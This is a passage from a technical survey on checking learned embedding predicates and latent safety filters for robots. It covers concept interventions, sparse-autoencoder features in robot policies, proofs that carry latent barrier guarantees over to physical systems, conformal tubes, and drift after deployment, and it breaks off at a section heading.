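Editing the image is a simple intervention that can reveal which concept a predicate relies on, which inspection alone cannot do. The probes in the previous section test only whether a concept can be read from an embedding. The predicate may ignore that concept and rely on another that happened to occur with it.

In the earlier two-number embedding, the first number represents liquid and the second represents the darkness of the floor. Suppose the floor is dark in every training recording with a spill and light in all the others, and a classifier learns the rule "spill if darkness exceeds 0.5". The classifier responds only to darkness, but it is right on every recording and a probe can read the liquid perfectly from the first number, so both results suggest that it detects liquid. For a spill on a dark floor, (1, 1), the classifier still reports a spill after the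 first number is changed to 0. If the second number is changed to 0 instead, the classifier no longer reports a spill, although the liquid is still there.

For a linear classifier with score a·z + b, this test only requires computing a·u, where u is the concept's direction, because increasing the concept by c changes the score by c(a·u). In the example, a is (0, 1) and the liquid direction is (1, 0), so changing the amount of liquid does not change the score. For other predicates, the engineer edits many embeddings along the concept's direction and counts how often the verdict changes, then repeats this with equally large edits in random directions. If the random edits change the verdict just as often, the predicate is no more sensitive to the concept than to a random direction.

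Edits to an embedding can create vectors that no camera image would produce. The alternative is to change the room itself, for instance by wiping up the liquid and leaving everything else in place, as in the scene pairs described earlier. This tests the encoder and the predicate together. If wiping up the liquid changes the verdict but editing the liquid direction does not, the predicate probably responds to something that disappeared with the liquid, such as a reflection.

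### Reading concepts through a vision-language model

Interventions need a direction for each concept, and finding one usually requires labelled images. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) obtain the directions from captions instead. Their results come from ResNet18, used to classify photographs into ten classes such as "truck" and "plane", not from a robot. Their direction for "metallic" is the average of the CLIP embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that converts ResNet18's embeddings into CLIP's as closely as possible. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's converted embedding and the concept's direction.

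The specifications are written as sentences that a reviewer can dispute. One is "if the network outputs *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". An equivalent for a household robot would be "if the predicate reports a spill, then *liquid* is stronger than *dark floor*".

Mangal and colleagues also try to prove such sentences for every embedding in a region, not only for recorded images. The problem reduces to linear inequalities because the last layer of ResNet18 is linear and both cosine similarities divide by the length of the converted embedding, which cancels when they are compared. A solver needs a few seconds to find the worst violation or show that none exists.

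In the two-number embedding, suppose a new classifier reports a spill when 2 × liquid + darkness is at least 1, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The solver looks for a reported spill in which darkness is at least as strong as liquid, and finds (0, 1), a dry, dark floor. If the region includes only floors with a darkness of at most 0.3, every reported spill has a liquid value of at least 0.35. Liquid then exceeds darkness in every reported spill, and the sentence is proved. The proof does not cover darker floors. It would also be worthless if the region were so narrow that liquid exceeded darkness everywhere in it, because the sentence would then hold for any classifier. The engineer can check whether the region is too narrow by running the solver again without the condition that the classifier reports a spill.

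The real results had the same limitation. For trucks, the solver found violations in a region that covered all the images the network classified as trucks. Violations were smaller in a region built only from correctly classified images, and smaller still in 11 separate boxes. Two of those boxes had no violations, but each contained only one point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that such properties hold only in small regions, and that a proof is valid only relative to the concept directions and the map. The map captured about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Concepts also differ in quality, and comparisons involving the concept "text" often failed even on ordinary pictures of trucks.

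*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map to locate the cause of an error. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. For each of the 145, the researchers converted ResNet18's embedding with the map and had CLIP classify the result. If CLIP was now wrong, they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder (61 images). If CLIP was still right, the embedding was probably sound and the error came from ResNet18's final classification layer (84 images). For an embedding predicate, the same procedure would distinguish errors caused by a bad encoder from those caused by badly chosen reference images or a wrong threshold.

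To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. With damage throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder. With damage to the final layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged a single block inside the encoder, it attributed only 28% to the encoder. The method also relies on an accurate map. Mangal and colleagues described a picture of a plane that CLIP recognised directly but classified as a ship after conversion. They took this as evidence that the two embedding spaces do not match exactly, whereas under Hu and colleagues' rule it counts as an encoder error.

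The paper's results for detecting errors at run time are weaker. Its introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the results table gives a total of 16.3% for misclassified images. That total is lower than the figure for every individual class, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

### Building the names into the predicate

An engineer can train a network to output concepts directly instead of looking for them in a finished embedding. A concept-bottleneck model first estimates named quantities, such as liquid 0.8, shadow 0.1 and person 0.0, and then makes its decision from these numbers alone. A reviewer can read the numbers, and can also overwrite the 0.8 with 0 and check that the alert stops. Hoxha and colleagues' monitor, described earlier, applies the same principle to robots, since each number it predicts is the robustness of a named condition.

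Concept names can still be misleading. Suppose the network outputs 0.81 for liquid on dark floors and 0.79 on pale ones. A fixed rule such as "liquid above 0.5" gives the same result for both, but a learned decision layer could use the difference to infer floor colour. To detect this, the engineer can round all the concept values and see whether accuracy falls.

Concept embedding models, which Kapoor and colleagues mention as future work, make this problem harder to rule out. They represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the estimated probability. The vectors preserve more detail than a single number, which tends to improve accuracy. But the network computes both vectors from the image, so even the "absent" vector for liquid can encode the colour of the floor. Overwriting the probability changes the mix, but the decision may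 still depend on that colour.

Both designs need labels for every concept and, like a detector with a fixed list of classes, can't represent a condition outside the list.

### Sparse features inside robot policies

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without a predefined list or labelled examples. Each vector inside a policy mixes many quantities, and a sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for OpenVLA's vectors of 4,096 numbers, with about 64 features active at a time.

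The features have no names at first, so Ahmed and colleagues name them from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". If a feature is active in 200 frames and the bowl is grasped in 190 of them, "bowl grasped" has a precision of 95%. If the bowl is grasped in 500 frames overall, the recall is 38%. A feature gets a name only if precision and recall each meet a minimum threshold, and keeps it only if they do so again on episodes that weren't used to choose the name.

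This shows that the feature and the concept occur together. To find out whether the policy uses the feature, the researchers clamp it at a high value at every step while the robot runs. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in which the arm made the named motion from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping random features at the same strength did not steer the arm.

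Ahmed and colleagues built a failure monitor from the named features. On the policy π0.5, it scored a random failure above a random success 99.1% of the time, about the same as a monitor that used the full vectors (98.8%), and it raised half as many false alarms. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so it also shows exactly how much each one contributed to an alarm. For example, if the gripper closes short of a bowl while "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor attributes the failure to a decision to close too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl.

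That diagnosis rests on two kinds of evidence. Decisions such as "gripper closing next" are tested by clamping, but "gripper near bowl" describes a state, and its name is based only on co-occurrence, so the policy might represent the bowl's position through some other feature. Clamping also pushes a feature far beyond its usual range, so it shows that the feature can move the arm but not how much the feature matters in normal operation.

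Jin and colleagues make smaller edits. They scale a feature up or down, or switch it off, and add only the resulting change to the policy's original vector. This avoids replacing the whole vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which can disable the robot.

| Policy and layer | Variance reproduced | Task success, original vector | Task success, reconstructed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
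| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the features reproduced 99.9% of the variance, but the robot failed every time. OpenVLA chooses each number in an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can shift the choice to a neighbouring value, and these errors accumulate. An explanation based on these features could therefore cover almost the entire vector but omit the part that the action depends on.

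The two policies also reacted differently to edits of single features. In OpenVLA, editing features that matched an event such as a grasp measurably reduced task success. The vision-language part of π0.5 hardly responded, while its action part failed after almost any edit to highly ranked features, regardless of the ranking method. Neither a lack of response nor a general failure identifies what a feature means. A policy may not respond because several features contain the same information, and any serious damage would cause a general failure. The evidence is much better when an edit produces a specific effect that the engineer predicted, such as "the arm will move down", and random edits do not.

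Researchers disagree about how widely the names apply. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the earlier study's method, which averaged the vectors of all image patches and words before fitting the autoencoder. They find many general features when they fit it to the individual vectors instead. Until others confirm this, a name established in one setting needs to be tested again in each new one.

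These features explain the policy's actions, but a separate embedding predicate may respond to something else. To explain the predicate, an engineer has to fit an autoencoder to the predicate's own encoder and repeat the interventions there. Jin and colleagues identify events from the gripper's path, so they would miss a slipping object or a spill that leaves this path unchanged.

Some driving policies write out their reasoning before they choose a path, which gives a more readable explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) treats this text as a candidate specification and checks whether the planned path agrees with it, but finds that its reliability varies with the type of driving decision. Agreement doesn't prove that the text influenced the path, since the policy could produce both from the same hidden cause. One test is to change "yield to the cyclist" to "no cyclist" in the text, keep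 the image the same, and see whether the path changes.

### Evidence for a safety review

Aviation is one example of how far existing rules cover such a component. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for tests derived from requirements and evidence of how completely those tests cover the software. Mavridou and colleagues point out that its designers did not have neural networks in mind, and that it remains mandatory for the conventional safety-critical software around them. G-34, a working group of the standards body SAE, is developing separate guidance for learned components. Under this division, the code that compares a distance with a threshold and evaluates the temporal formula would be ordinary software. The encoder, which largely determines the verdict, would need another kind of evidence.

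Mavridou and colleagues suggest measuring coverage with a vision-language model. A test image covers a feature such as "wet floor" if its CLIP similarity to that phrase exceeds a threshold, so nobody has to label the images. But if the predicate also uses CLIP, the coverage measure will share its errors. For example, CLIP could fail to recognise clear water on pale tiles, so the predicate would not detect it and the coverage count would omit it. A person should therefore label at least a sample of the images.

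An engineer can also give the reviewer a list of predictions written before the tests: wiping up the liquid will end the alert, but replacing the floor tiles, lowering the blinds or putting a yellow glove on the table will not change it. The predictions are plain statements about the room, so the reviewer can add missing ones. A failed prediction shows which part of the scene the predicate should have ignored.

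## Carrying a proof from the embedding to the physical robot

Tests on recorded and staged scenes can give a reviewer good reason to trust a predicate, but they cannot prove that the arm will never touch a person's hand. A mathematical proof could, and one seems feasible with a world model because its latent states have far fewer dimensions than camera images. But such a proof is about embeddings, and it applies to the physical robot only under further conditions. Control theorists have recently worked out several of these conditions, mostly on small simulated systems.

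### What a margin of 0.08 means in metres

At step 12 of the earlier grasp example, the predicate had a robustness of about 0.08, which is a distance in embedding space. To infer a physical distance in metres from it, we need a suitable bound on how fast η, the representation map from physical states to embeddings, can change.

For a hazard, the engineer needs an upper bound, K, on how far the embedding can move per metre of physical movement. If the current embedding is at least 0.08 from the embedding of every unsafe state, the robot is at least 0.08/K metres from every unsafe state, because a shorter movement could not change the embedding by 0.08. This distance is 20 cm if K = 0.4 and 1 cm if K = 8.

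A real predicate measures the distance to a few hazard pictures, not to every unsafe state, so the argument needs another assumption. With one picture, the assumption is that the embeddings of all unsafe states lie within ε of it. A robustness of 0.08 for "the distance to the picture is more than ε" means that the current embedding is ε + 0.08 from the picture, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 0.08 from the embedding of every unsafe state. The assumption amounts to perfect recall, which conformal calibration provides only for a chosen share of runs. Like the earlier 2ε rule, the argument does not apply to cosine or chamfer distance.

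A goal instead needs a positive lower bound on how much the embedding changes per metre, so that close embeddings imply close states. No such bound exists if two different states share an embedding. The idealised ceiling camera, which outputs only the horizontal gap between gripper and hand, has K = 1, so a margin of 0.08 from the hazard is 8 cm in physical space. But if the goal is to bring the gripper within 0.1 m of a cup, an embedding of 0.02 gives a robustness of 0.08 even when the gripper is a metre above the cup.

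Nobody knows K for a real camera in a real kitchen. An engineer can estimate it by comparing pairs of recorded frames, but the largest ratio found is only a lower bound on K, so using it can overstate the margin in metres. K is probably very large in some places. For example, a hand emerging from behind a bottle can change many pixels by moving a few millimetres, which makes the guaranteed distance tiny.

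### The missing description of the images

A proof made before deployment must cover every input the robot could receive. For a state-based controller, the engineer can describe these inputs with a few ranges, such as joint angles between −90 and 90 degrees. The images a household robot might receive have no comparable description.

One option is to let each pixel of a recorded image vary by, say, 2%. This covers sensor noise, but it doesn't cover a hand ten centimetres further left, because moving the hand changes some pixels from white to skin-coloured. Ranges wide enough to include that change would also include a vast number of images that no camera produces, such as random static, and the predicate would probably fail on some of them.

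The correct set contains the images of all physical states the robot might encounter. Writing it down requires a formula for the observation function that accounts for every object, lamp and reflection. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) treats both this function and the physical state as unknown. An engineer could substitute a rendering program, but the proof would then apply only to the rendered kitchen.

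### A margin for errors in the latent model

Another approach starts from the physical state and treats the encoder as a function of it. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask when a safety proof for a latent model also holds for the system the model represents.

The first step is to translate the safe set into the latent space by encoding every unsafe state and removing the resulting embeddings. The embeddings that remain form the induced safe set, so an embedding belongs to it only if no unsafe state shares it. With the ceiling camera, the unsafe states are those with the hand nearer than 0.5 m, so the induced safe set contains the embeddings of at least 0.5, as in the earlier cautious predicate.

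The proof then uses a latent barrier function φ, as some of the safety filters described earlier do. This function is non-negative only inside the induced safe set, and the controller must keep φ's rate of change at or above −αφ. For example, if α is 0.5 per second and φ is 0.4, φ must not fall faster than 0.2 per second, and when φ is 0, it must not fall at all.

This holds for the latent model, but the true embedding may move differently. Lutkus and colleagues call the difference between the embedding's true and predicted velocities the conjugacy error. Let γ be the largest size of this error, and let L be the largest change in φ per unit of embedding distance. The error can make φ fall faster by up to Lγ, so the true rate of change of φ is at least −αφ − Lγ. This lower limit reaches zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so φ cannot fall below that value. Under some technical conditions, the physical system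 stays safe if the whole region with φ ≥ −Lγ/α lies inside the induced safe set.

In one example, Lutkus and colleagues simulate two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 length units apart. The encoder reduces the state from six numbers to three: two for the relative position and one for the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance can push that vehicle at up to 1 unit per second, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance between the vehicles minus a chosen limit, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the controller enforces a limit of 5 to guarantee 4.5. The controlled vehicle reached its goal without a violation, although the disturbance always pushed it towards the other vehicle.

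The margin translates directly into physical distance here because the researchers designed the encoder by hand to preserve relative position exactly. This translation is not available with a learned encoder, and γ is a worst case over a whole region of states, so estimates from samples can only be too low. The second example uses a learned two-number encoder for a cart that balances a pole, and the researchers estimated the required constants on a grid. They state that this does not rigorously verify the system and leave control from camera images to future work.

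### The fiber defect

The induced safe set excludes an embedding if even one unsafe state maps to it. *Latent Safety Filters* instead measures how much safety varies within a fiber, the set of states with the same embedding. It uses a physical safety function h, which is negative in unsafe states. For the arm, h could be the distance to the hand minus 0.5 m.

For each fiber, the engineer chooses a reference state. The fiber defect is the largest drop in h from that state to any other reachable state on the fiber. With the ceiling camera, the states (0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0) share the embedding 0.3. Their distances to the hand are 0.67 m and 0.3 m, so h is 0.17 in the first state and −0.20 in the second. If the first is the reference and the second has the lowest h of the reachable states on the fiber, the defect is 0.37.

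The transfer bound has three conditions. The barrier φ must satisfy the inequality from the previous argument, so that it never falls below −Lγ/α. The defect must be at most some finite number D on every reachable fiber. And φ must never exceed the value of h at the reference state, which the paper calls calibration. The proof is then a chain of three inequalities. Let s be the robot's current state and r the reference state with the same embedding:

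h(s) ≥ h(r) − D ≥ φ − D ≥ −Lγ/α − D

The first inequality follows from the definition of the defect, the second from calibration, and the third from the limit on φ. Choosing the worst state of each fiber as its reference would make the defect zero, but calibration would then require φ to be lower by the same amount.

Suppose L = 1, γ = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.3. The model error lowers the bound on h by 1 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the defect lowers it by another 0.3, so h never falls below −0.4. Every negative value of h is a violation, so this bound does not yet guarantee safety. For the arm, it guarantees only that the gripper stays at least 0.1 m from the hand, but the rule requires 0.5 m.

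To turn the bound into a guarantee, the designer makes the controller enforce φ − 0.4 instead of φ. Model error can then push φ no lower than 0.3, so h is at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. However, the controller may be unable to enforce the new rule. At φ = 0.4, the original rule allowed φ to fall by 0.2 per second, but the new one requires the controller to stop it from falling, so the designer has to prove again that some action can do this. Also, if φ never reaches 0.3, the guarantee covers no starting state.

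Calibration also settles the units. φ must stay below a quantity in metres, so φ is in metres and L is in metres per unit of embedding distance. But a threshold on embedding distance does not automatically satisfy the calibration condition, because the engineer needs the true states on each fiber to check it.

The defect stays finite if the information the encoder drops decays on its own, as it might for sloshing water that settles quickly. Suppose the hidden part of the state starts within 0.1 of zero and decays at a rate of 2 per second, while an outside influence pushes it by up to 0.2 per second. Its size then never exceeds 0.1 + 0.2/2 = 0.2, so two states on the same fiber are at most 0.4 apart. If h changes by at most 0.75 per unit of the hidden state, the defect is at most 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

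### A system that no certificate can cover

The same paper constructs a system for which no certificate exists, however good the latent model is. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the encoder outputs only p. The action u moves p directly, while q changes by itself:

dp/dt = u

dq/dt = b·p − a·q

If a is negative, q grows instead of decaying. Safety is h = 1 − p − 0.5q, and the controller always chooses u = 0. Suppose a = −1 and two runs start at p = 0, one with q = 0 and the other with q = 0.1.

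| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding in both runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h when q starts at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h when q starts at 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 | −0.004 | −1.73 |

The latent model "the embedding changes at rate u" is exact, so γ = 0. The latent barrier 1 − z equals 1 throughout both runs and satisfies the barrier inequality. But a certificate would have to stay below h in the second run, where h falls without limit. Because z stays at 0, any function of the embedding keeps a single finite value, and h eventually drops below it. This does not contradict Lutkus and colleagues' theorem, because every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the induced safe set is empty.

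A monitor that receives only embeddings and actions cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one either, because its inputs are identical in both. A longer memory or a larger network would not change this. Comparing the model's predictions with the actual embeddings would not help, since the prediction error is zero in both runs.

The result depends on three conditions, and removing any one of them makes some kind of guarantee possible.

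| Condition | How to remove it | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding never reveals q | Let q influence p, by adding c·q to dp/dt | A program can work out q from the motion of the embedding |
| q grows | Make a positive | q stays within a band, so the defect is finite |
| h falls without limit as q grows | Replace q in h by tanh(q), which never exceeds 1 | The function 0.5 − z is a certificate |

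In the last case, h is 1 − p − 0.5·tanh(q), which is never below 0.5 − p, so keeping p at or below 0.5 is safe even though q is still hidden and growing. In the first case, the program divides by c to recover q, so if c is 0.01, the division magnifies any measurement error a hundredfold.

A finite defect can still be large enough to make h negative. With b = 1, a positive a and p fixed at 0.5, the latent barrier stays at 0.5 while q settles at 0.5/a. If a is 0.8 and q starts no higher than 0.8, h never falls below 0.1. If a is 0.25, q approaches 2 and h approaches −0.5, even though q decays and the latent model is exact.

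These cases differ in what control theory calls detectability. A system is detectable from a measurement if all quantities that never affect the measurement die out on their own. *Latent Safety Filters* defines a weaker property, safety-detectability, which allows these quantities to grow as long as h does not depend on them. For linear systems under some boundedness conditions, the paper proves that a calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin if the system is safety-detectable, and that no continuous certificate exists otherwise. An engineer can check safety-detectability from a linear system's matrices before training a policy, but there is no equally simple test for a nonlinear robot with a camera.

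### How the two margins behave for learned encoders

A cart that balances a pole on a track is a physical example of the construction. The cart must stay within 2 m of the centre. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed supports an exact latent model, because the pole's motion under a given force does not depend on the cart's position. Two simulated runs had identical embeddings throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

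The researchers then trained encoders that compress the system's four state variables into an embedding of two numbers. They trained thirty plain encoders to predict the motion of the embedding and imitate an expert controller. They trained thirty others to do the same and also keep the cart's position recoverable from the embedding. The cart left the track with one plain encoder, so the researchers excluded that encoder from the comparison.

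| Result | Plain encoders | With recoverable position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The latent-model error was, if anything, higher for the better encoders, so an engineer could not have picked them out by prediction quality alone. The fiber defect separated the two groups completely. The last row uses α = 4. With α = 1, the model error counts four times as much in the bound, which then leaves a usable region for only 3 of the 30 encoders with recoverable position.

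These figures show only where the bound could be useful. They do not show that controllers using the plain encoders were less safe, since all 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track. The excluded encoder suggests how the difference can matter in practice, because its cart reached the edge of the track while the latent barrier was still at 0.26. All the estimates come from sampled states, so they don't certify any encoder.

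The experiment also relied on the cart's true position, both during training and when estimating the defect. Mootz and colleagues note that engineers usually have only recorded transitions labelled safe or unsafe. With such labels, h takes only two values, and the worst-case defect equals one if any fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe outcome. Because the worst-case defect then cannot rank encoders, Mootz and colleagues use overlap instead.

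### Dividing the latent space into cells

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) proves properties of a continuous system by replacing it with a finite graph. The method divides a low-dimensional latent space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever a state in the first might move to the second. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, every physical state that maps to that cell satisfies the requirement.

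States in the same fiber share an embedding but can have different embeddings one step later. The researchers therefore learn a set of possible next embeddings for each current one, with a bound on the error. They label a cell unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and label it a goal only if no state outside the goal does. In the experiments, they set the confidence that the graph captures the true system at 99.999%.

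In the largest experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings from a laser scanner. These readings and the robot's two position coordinates made up a state of 26 numbers, which the encoder compressed to two. The method verified about 48% of the latent space, and building the graph took about 1.7 hours. Some of the other 52% may also be safe, since the method could not decide some of the cells.

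The proof assumes that the state is fully measurable and free of noise, that the dynamics are smooth enough for the error bounds to hold, and that the engineer knows which states the system can reach in one step. The encoder must belong to a restricted class of convex networks, which rules out a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2. The engineer can list several unsafe regions, but each must be convex, as must the goal, so the average of any two observations in a region must also lie in that region. This suits a rectangular obstacle, but a region containing two photographs of spills must also contain their average, a double exposure, and it is unclear what it would mean for that image to be unsafe. Reed and colleagues avoid having to describe camera images by including the laser readings in the state, since ranges of numbers can describe those readings.

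### The worst case over an uncertain state

A latent barrier can also give the wrong answer because the robot's estimate of its own state is slightly off. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a set that contains the true state. The set is a zonotope, a box-like shape that is easy to pass through a network. The program computes a second set, guaranteed to contain all the corresponding embeddings, and evaluates the barrier at the worst point in it. For example, if the barrier is 0.30 at the centre and the uncertainty can lower it by 0.20 in one direction and 0.15 in another, the worst value is −0.05, which a check of the centre alone would miss.

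The test system was a simulated quadrotor that carried a load on a rod through a gate. The quadrotor cleared the gate without a collision in all five flights with the worst-case check, one of five with the ordinary check, and two of five with a fixed safety margin. With so few flights, the advantage over the fixed margin could be due to chance. In 4.1% of evaluations, the ordinary check indicated safety but the worst-case check did not.

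Wu and colleagues did not prove that the better flights were safe. The learned latent model's conjugacy error reached 2.46, and after subtracting its effect, all three barriers had negative margins, between −2.33 and −0.67. They acknowledge that the model does not yet achieve certified transfer. Their set also differs from a fiber because it covers error in the state estimate. Better sensors reduce that error, but they don't change the size of a fiber, which depends on the encoder.

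### Conformal tubes from camera images

Nath and colleagues' method, SLS², comes closest to the setting of an embedding predicate because it works from camera images without access to the physical state. Its guarantee allows some probability of failure. A world model predicts the next latent state, and conformal calibration on held-out transitions gives an error set around each prediction. The planner computes a tube, a sequence of sets that should contain the true latent states, and designs a feedback controller to keep the tube narrow. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays in a region that a calibrated classifier labels safe and that resembles the training data.

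By the theorem, the true latent states remain inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. For a plan of T steps, the method allows each step an error probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, this is 0.005 per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions.

The method satisfied the constraints in most simulated tests, each with 35 random starts and goals. In Reacher, the arm had to keep a joint within a narrow range of angles. In Cube, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the constraint.

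| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Planner with the same constraints but no tube | 100 | 30.6 | 69.4 |
| Latent reachability filter | 100 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Planner without constraints | 0 | 0 | 54.3 |

The large gap between the top two rows for Cube and Rope suggests that allowing for prediction errors accounted for much of the difference. The researchers also tested their planner on a real pair of robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

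The theorem has two limits. It assumes that prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which is doubtful for planned actions, as in the maze experiment. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on varied random runs, but this does not prove it. The theorem also covers only latent states. In the two-run example with the hidden coordinate q, prediction is perfect, so the tube would always contain the true embedding even while the physical system became unsafe. Any guarantee of physical safety therefore depends on the classifier, whose calibration limits how often it accepts a randomly chosen unsafe image but not how often a run becomes unsafe.

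### Training an encoder to keep unstable motion

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common training objective can fail to preserve the quantities that grow, which makes the impossibility result matter more. The first term of the objective trains a JEPA model to predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. The second term spreads the latent states out so that the encoder cannot satisfy the first by giving every image the same embedding.

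If one coordinate of a system doubles at every step and another independently halves, an encoder that outputs only the halving coordinate allows perfect prediction. With suitable scaling, its outputs can also have exactly the spread that the second term requires, so the objective can reach its minimum even though the encoder omits the doubling coordinate. Toso and colleagues also prove that, for linear systems, a controller using only the latent state can stabilise the physical system if and only if the system is detectable from that latent state. The system in this example is not detectable from the encoder's output, so no controller using only that output can stabilise it.

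To fix this, Toso and colleagues add a network that must reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latent states at its start and end. If two action sequences lead to different physical states with the same embedding, the network has no way to determine which sequence the robot carried out. Perfect reconstruction therefore forces the encoder to keep every direction in which the actions can move the state over the length of the sequence. The proof covers linear systems, and they report that the method also helped in three nonlinear simulated tasks with camera images.

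*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) argues that perfect reconstruction guarantees that a stabilising controller exists, but that an engineer may still be unable to find it using the learned latent model. The paper proposes a different training loss and proves, for linear systems, that a controller designed entirely on the resulting latent model stabilises the original system.

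Stabilising a system is also a narrower aim than keeping it safe. In the two-coordinate example, the action moves p, and p influences q unless b is zero, so reconstructing actions over two or more steps would force a large enough encoder to keep q. If b were zero, no action would affect q, and the encoder could drop it without making the actions harder to reconstruct. The robot's actions often don't affect how a person's hand moves, so an encoder for the kitchen arm would still need training data and safety labels that make it represent the hand.

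## Keeping a predicate valid after deployment

Every test, calibration and proof described so far applies to one encoder, one camera and a particular set of rooms and robot behaviours. After deployment, the owner may lay a new carpet or a software update may change the encoder, and the predicate's value may no longer mean what it did. This drift takes four forms, and each needs a different repair, so an engineer has to find out which one has occurred.

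| What has changed | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scene or sensor | New carpet, dirty lens | A hazard staged exactly as before has a different distance to the target |
| Encoder | Retraining or a software update | A stored image produces a different embedding |
| Robot behaviour | A new policy, or a filter that makes the robot back away | Logged speeds, routes and viewpoints change, but stored images and staged hazards give the same distances |
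| Accuracy of the world model | A slippery floor | The next camera image disagrees with the prediction |

A printed card can help distinguish a dirty lens from a new carpet. If the card fills the camera's view, the carpet cannot affect the card's embedding, so a change in that embedding suggests that the camera or the lighting has changed.

### How much of the guarantee survives a change

The conformal guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. If they are not, the possible loss depends on the total variation distance t between the old and new distributions of runs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For any fixed threshold, the probability that the predicate detects every positive frame of a run can therefore fall by at most t, so a guarantee of 1 − α becomes at worst 1 − α − t. With α = 0.10 and t = 0.05,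 the guarantee falls from 90% to 85%.

If one run in twenty takes place in a newly furnished room and the others are as before, t is at most 0.05. If the robot moves permanently to a home with a different floor, t can be 1. The formula then gives no guarantee, although the predicate may still work. The guarantee would still hold if the new floor didn't affect the distances, because only changes in the distances matter. But checking this requires labelled hazard runs in the new home, and the engineer could use those runs to recalibrate the threshold instead.

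A change in the mixture of hazards can also weaken the guarantee. In the earlier maze example, the filter accepted 0.33% of wall hazards and 15% of block hazards, but only 1.8% overall, because one hazard in ten involved the block. If half of all hazards later involve the block, t is 0.4 and the formula gives an upper bound of 41.8% on the miss rate. The actual rate would be about 7.7%, the average of 0.33% and 15%. This is far below the bound but still about four times the original rate, with the same camera, encoder and threshold.

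### A small shift in distances

Sometimes the worst case does occur, and the guarantee drops by the full total variation distance. Suppose each run's largest distance between a spill frame and the target is spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40, so a threshold of 0.38 detects every spill frame in 90% of runs. If a dusty lens then adds 0.02 to every distance, the range becomes 0.22 to 0.42, and the same threshold detects every spill frame in only 80% of runs. That drop of 0.10 equals the total variation distance, because a tenth of the new runs lie above 0.40, where there were none before.

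A shift also changes individual verdicts. In the grasp example from Kapoor and colleagues, the monitor should raise its first alert at step 15, when the distance exceeds 0.409.

| Shift | Step 12 | Step 13 | Step 14 | Step 15 | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 | Step 15, correct |
| −0.02 | 0.307 | 0.354 | 0.383 | 0.407 | None |
| +0.01 | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.413 | 0.437 | Step 14, too early |

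Larger distances make this monitor raise false alerts but make a spill predicate miss spills, so a robot that uses both can't correct for drift by moving all its thresholds in the same direction.

### Why a new encoder voids the stored targets

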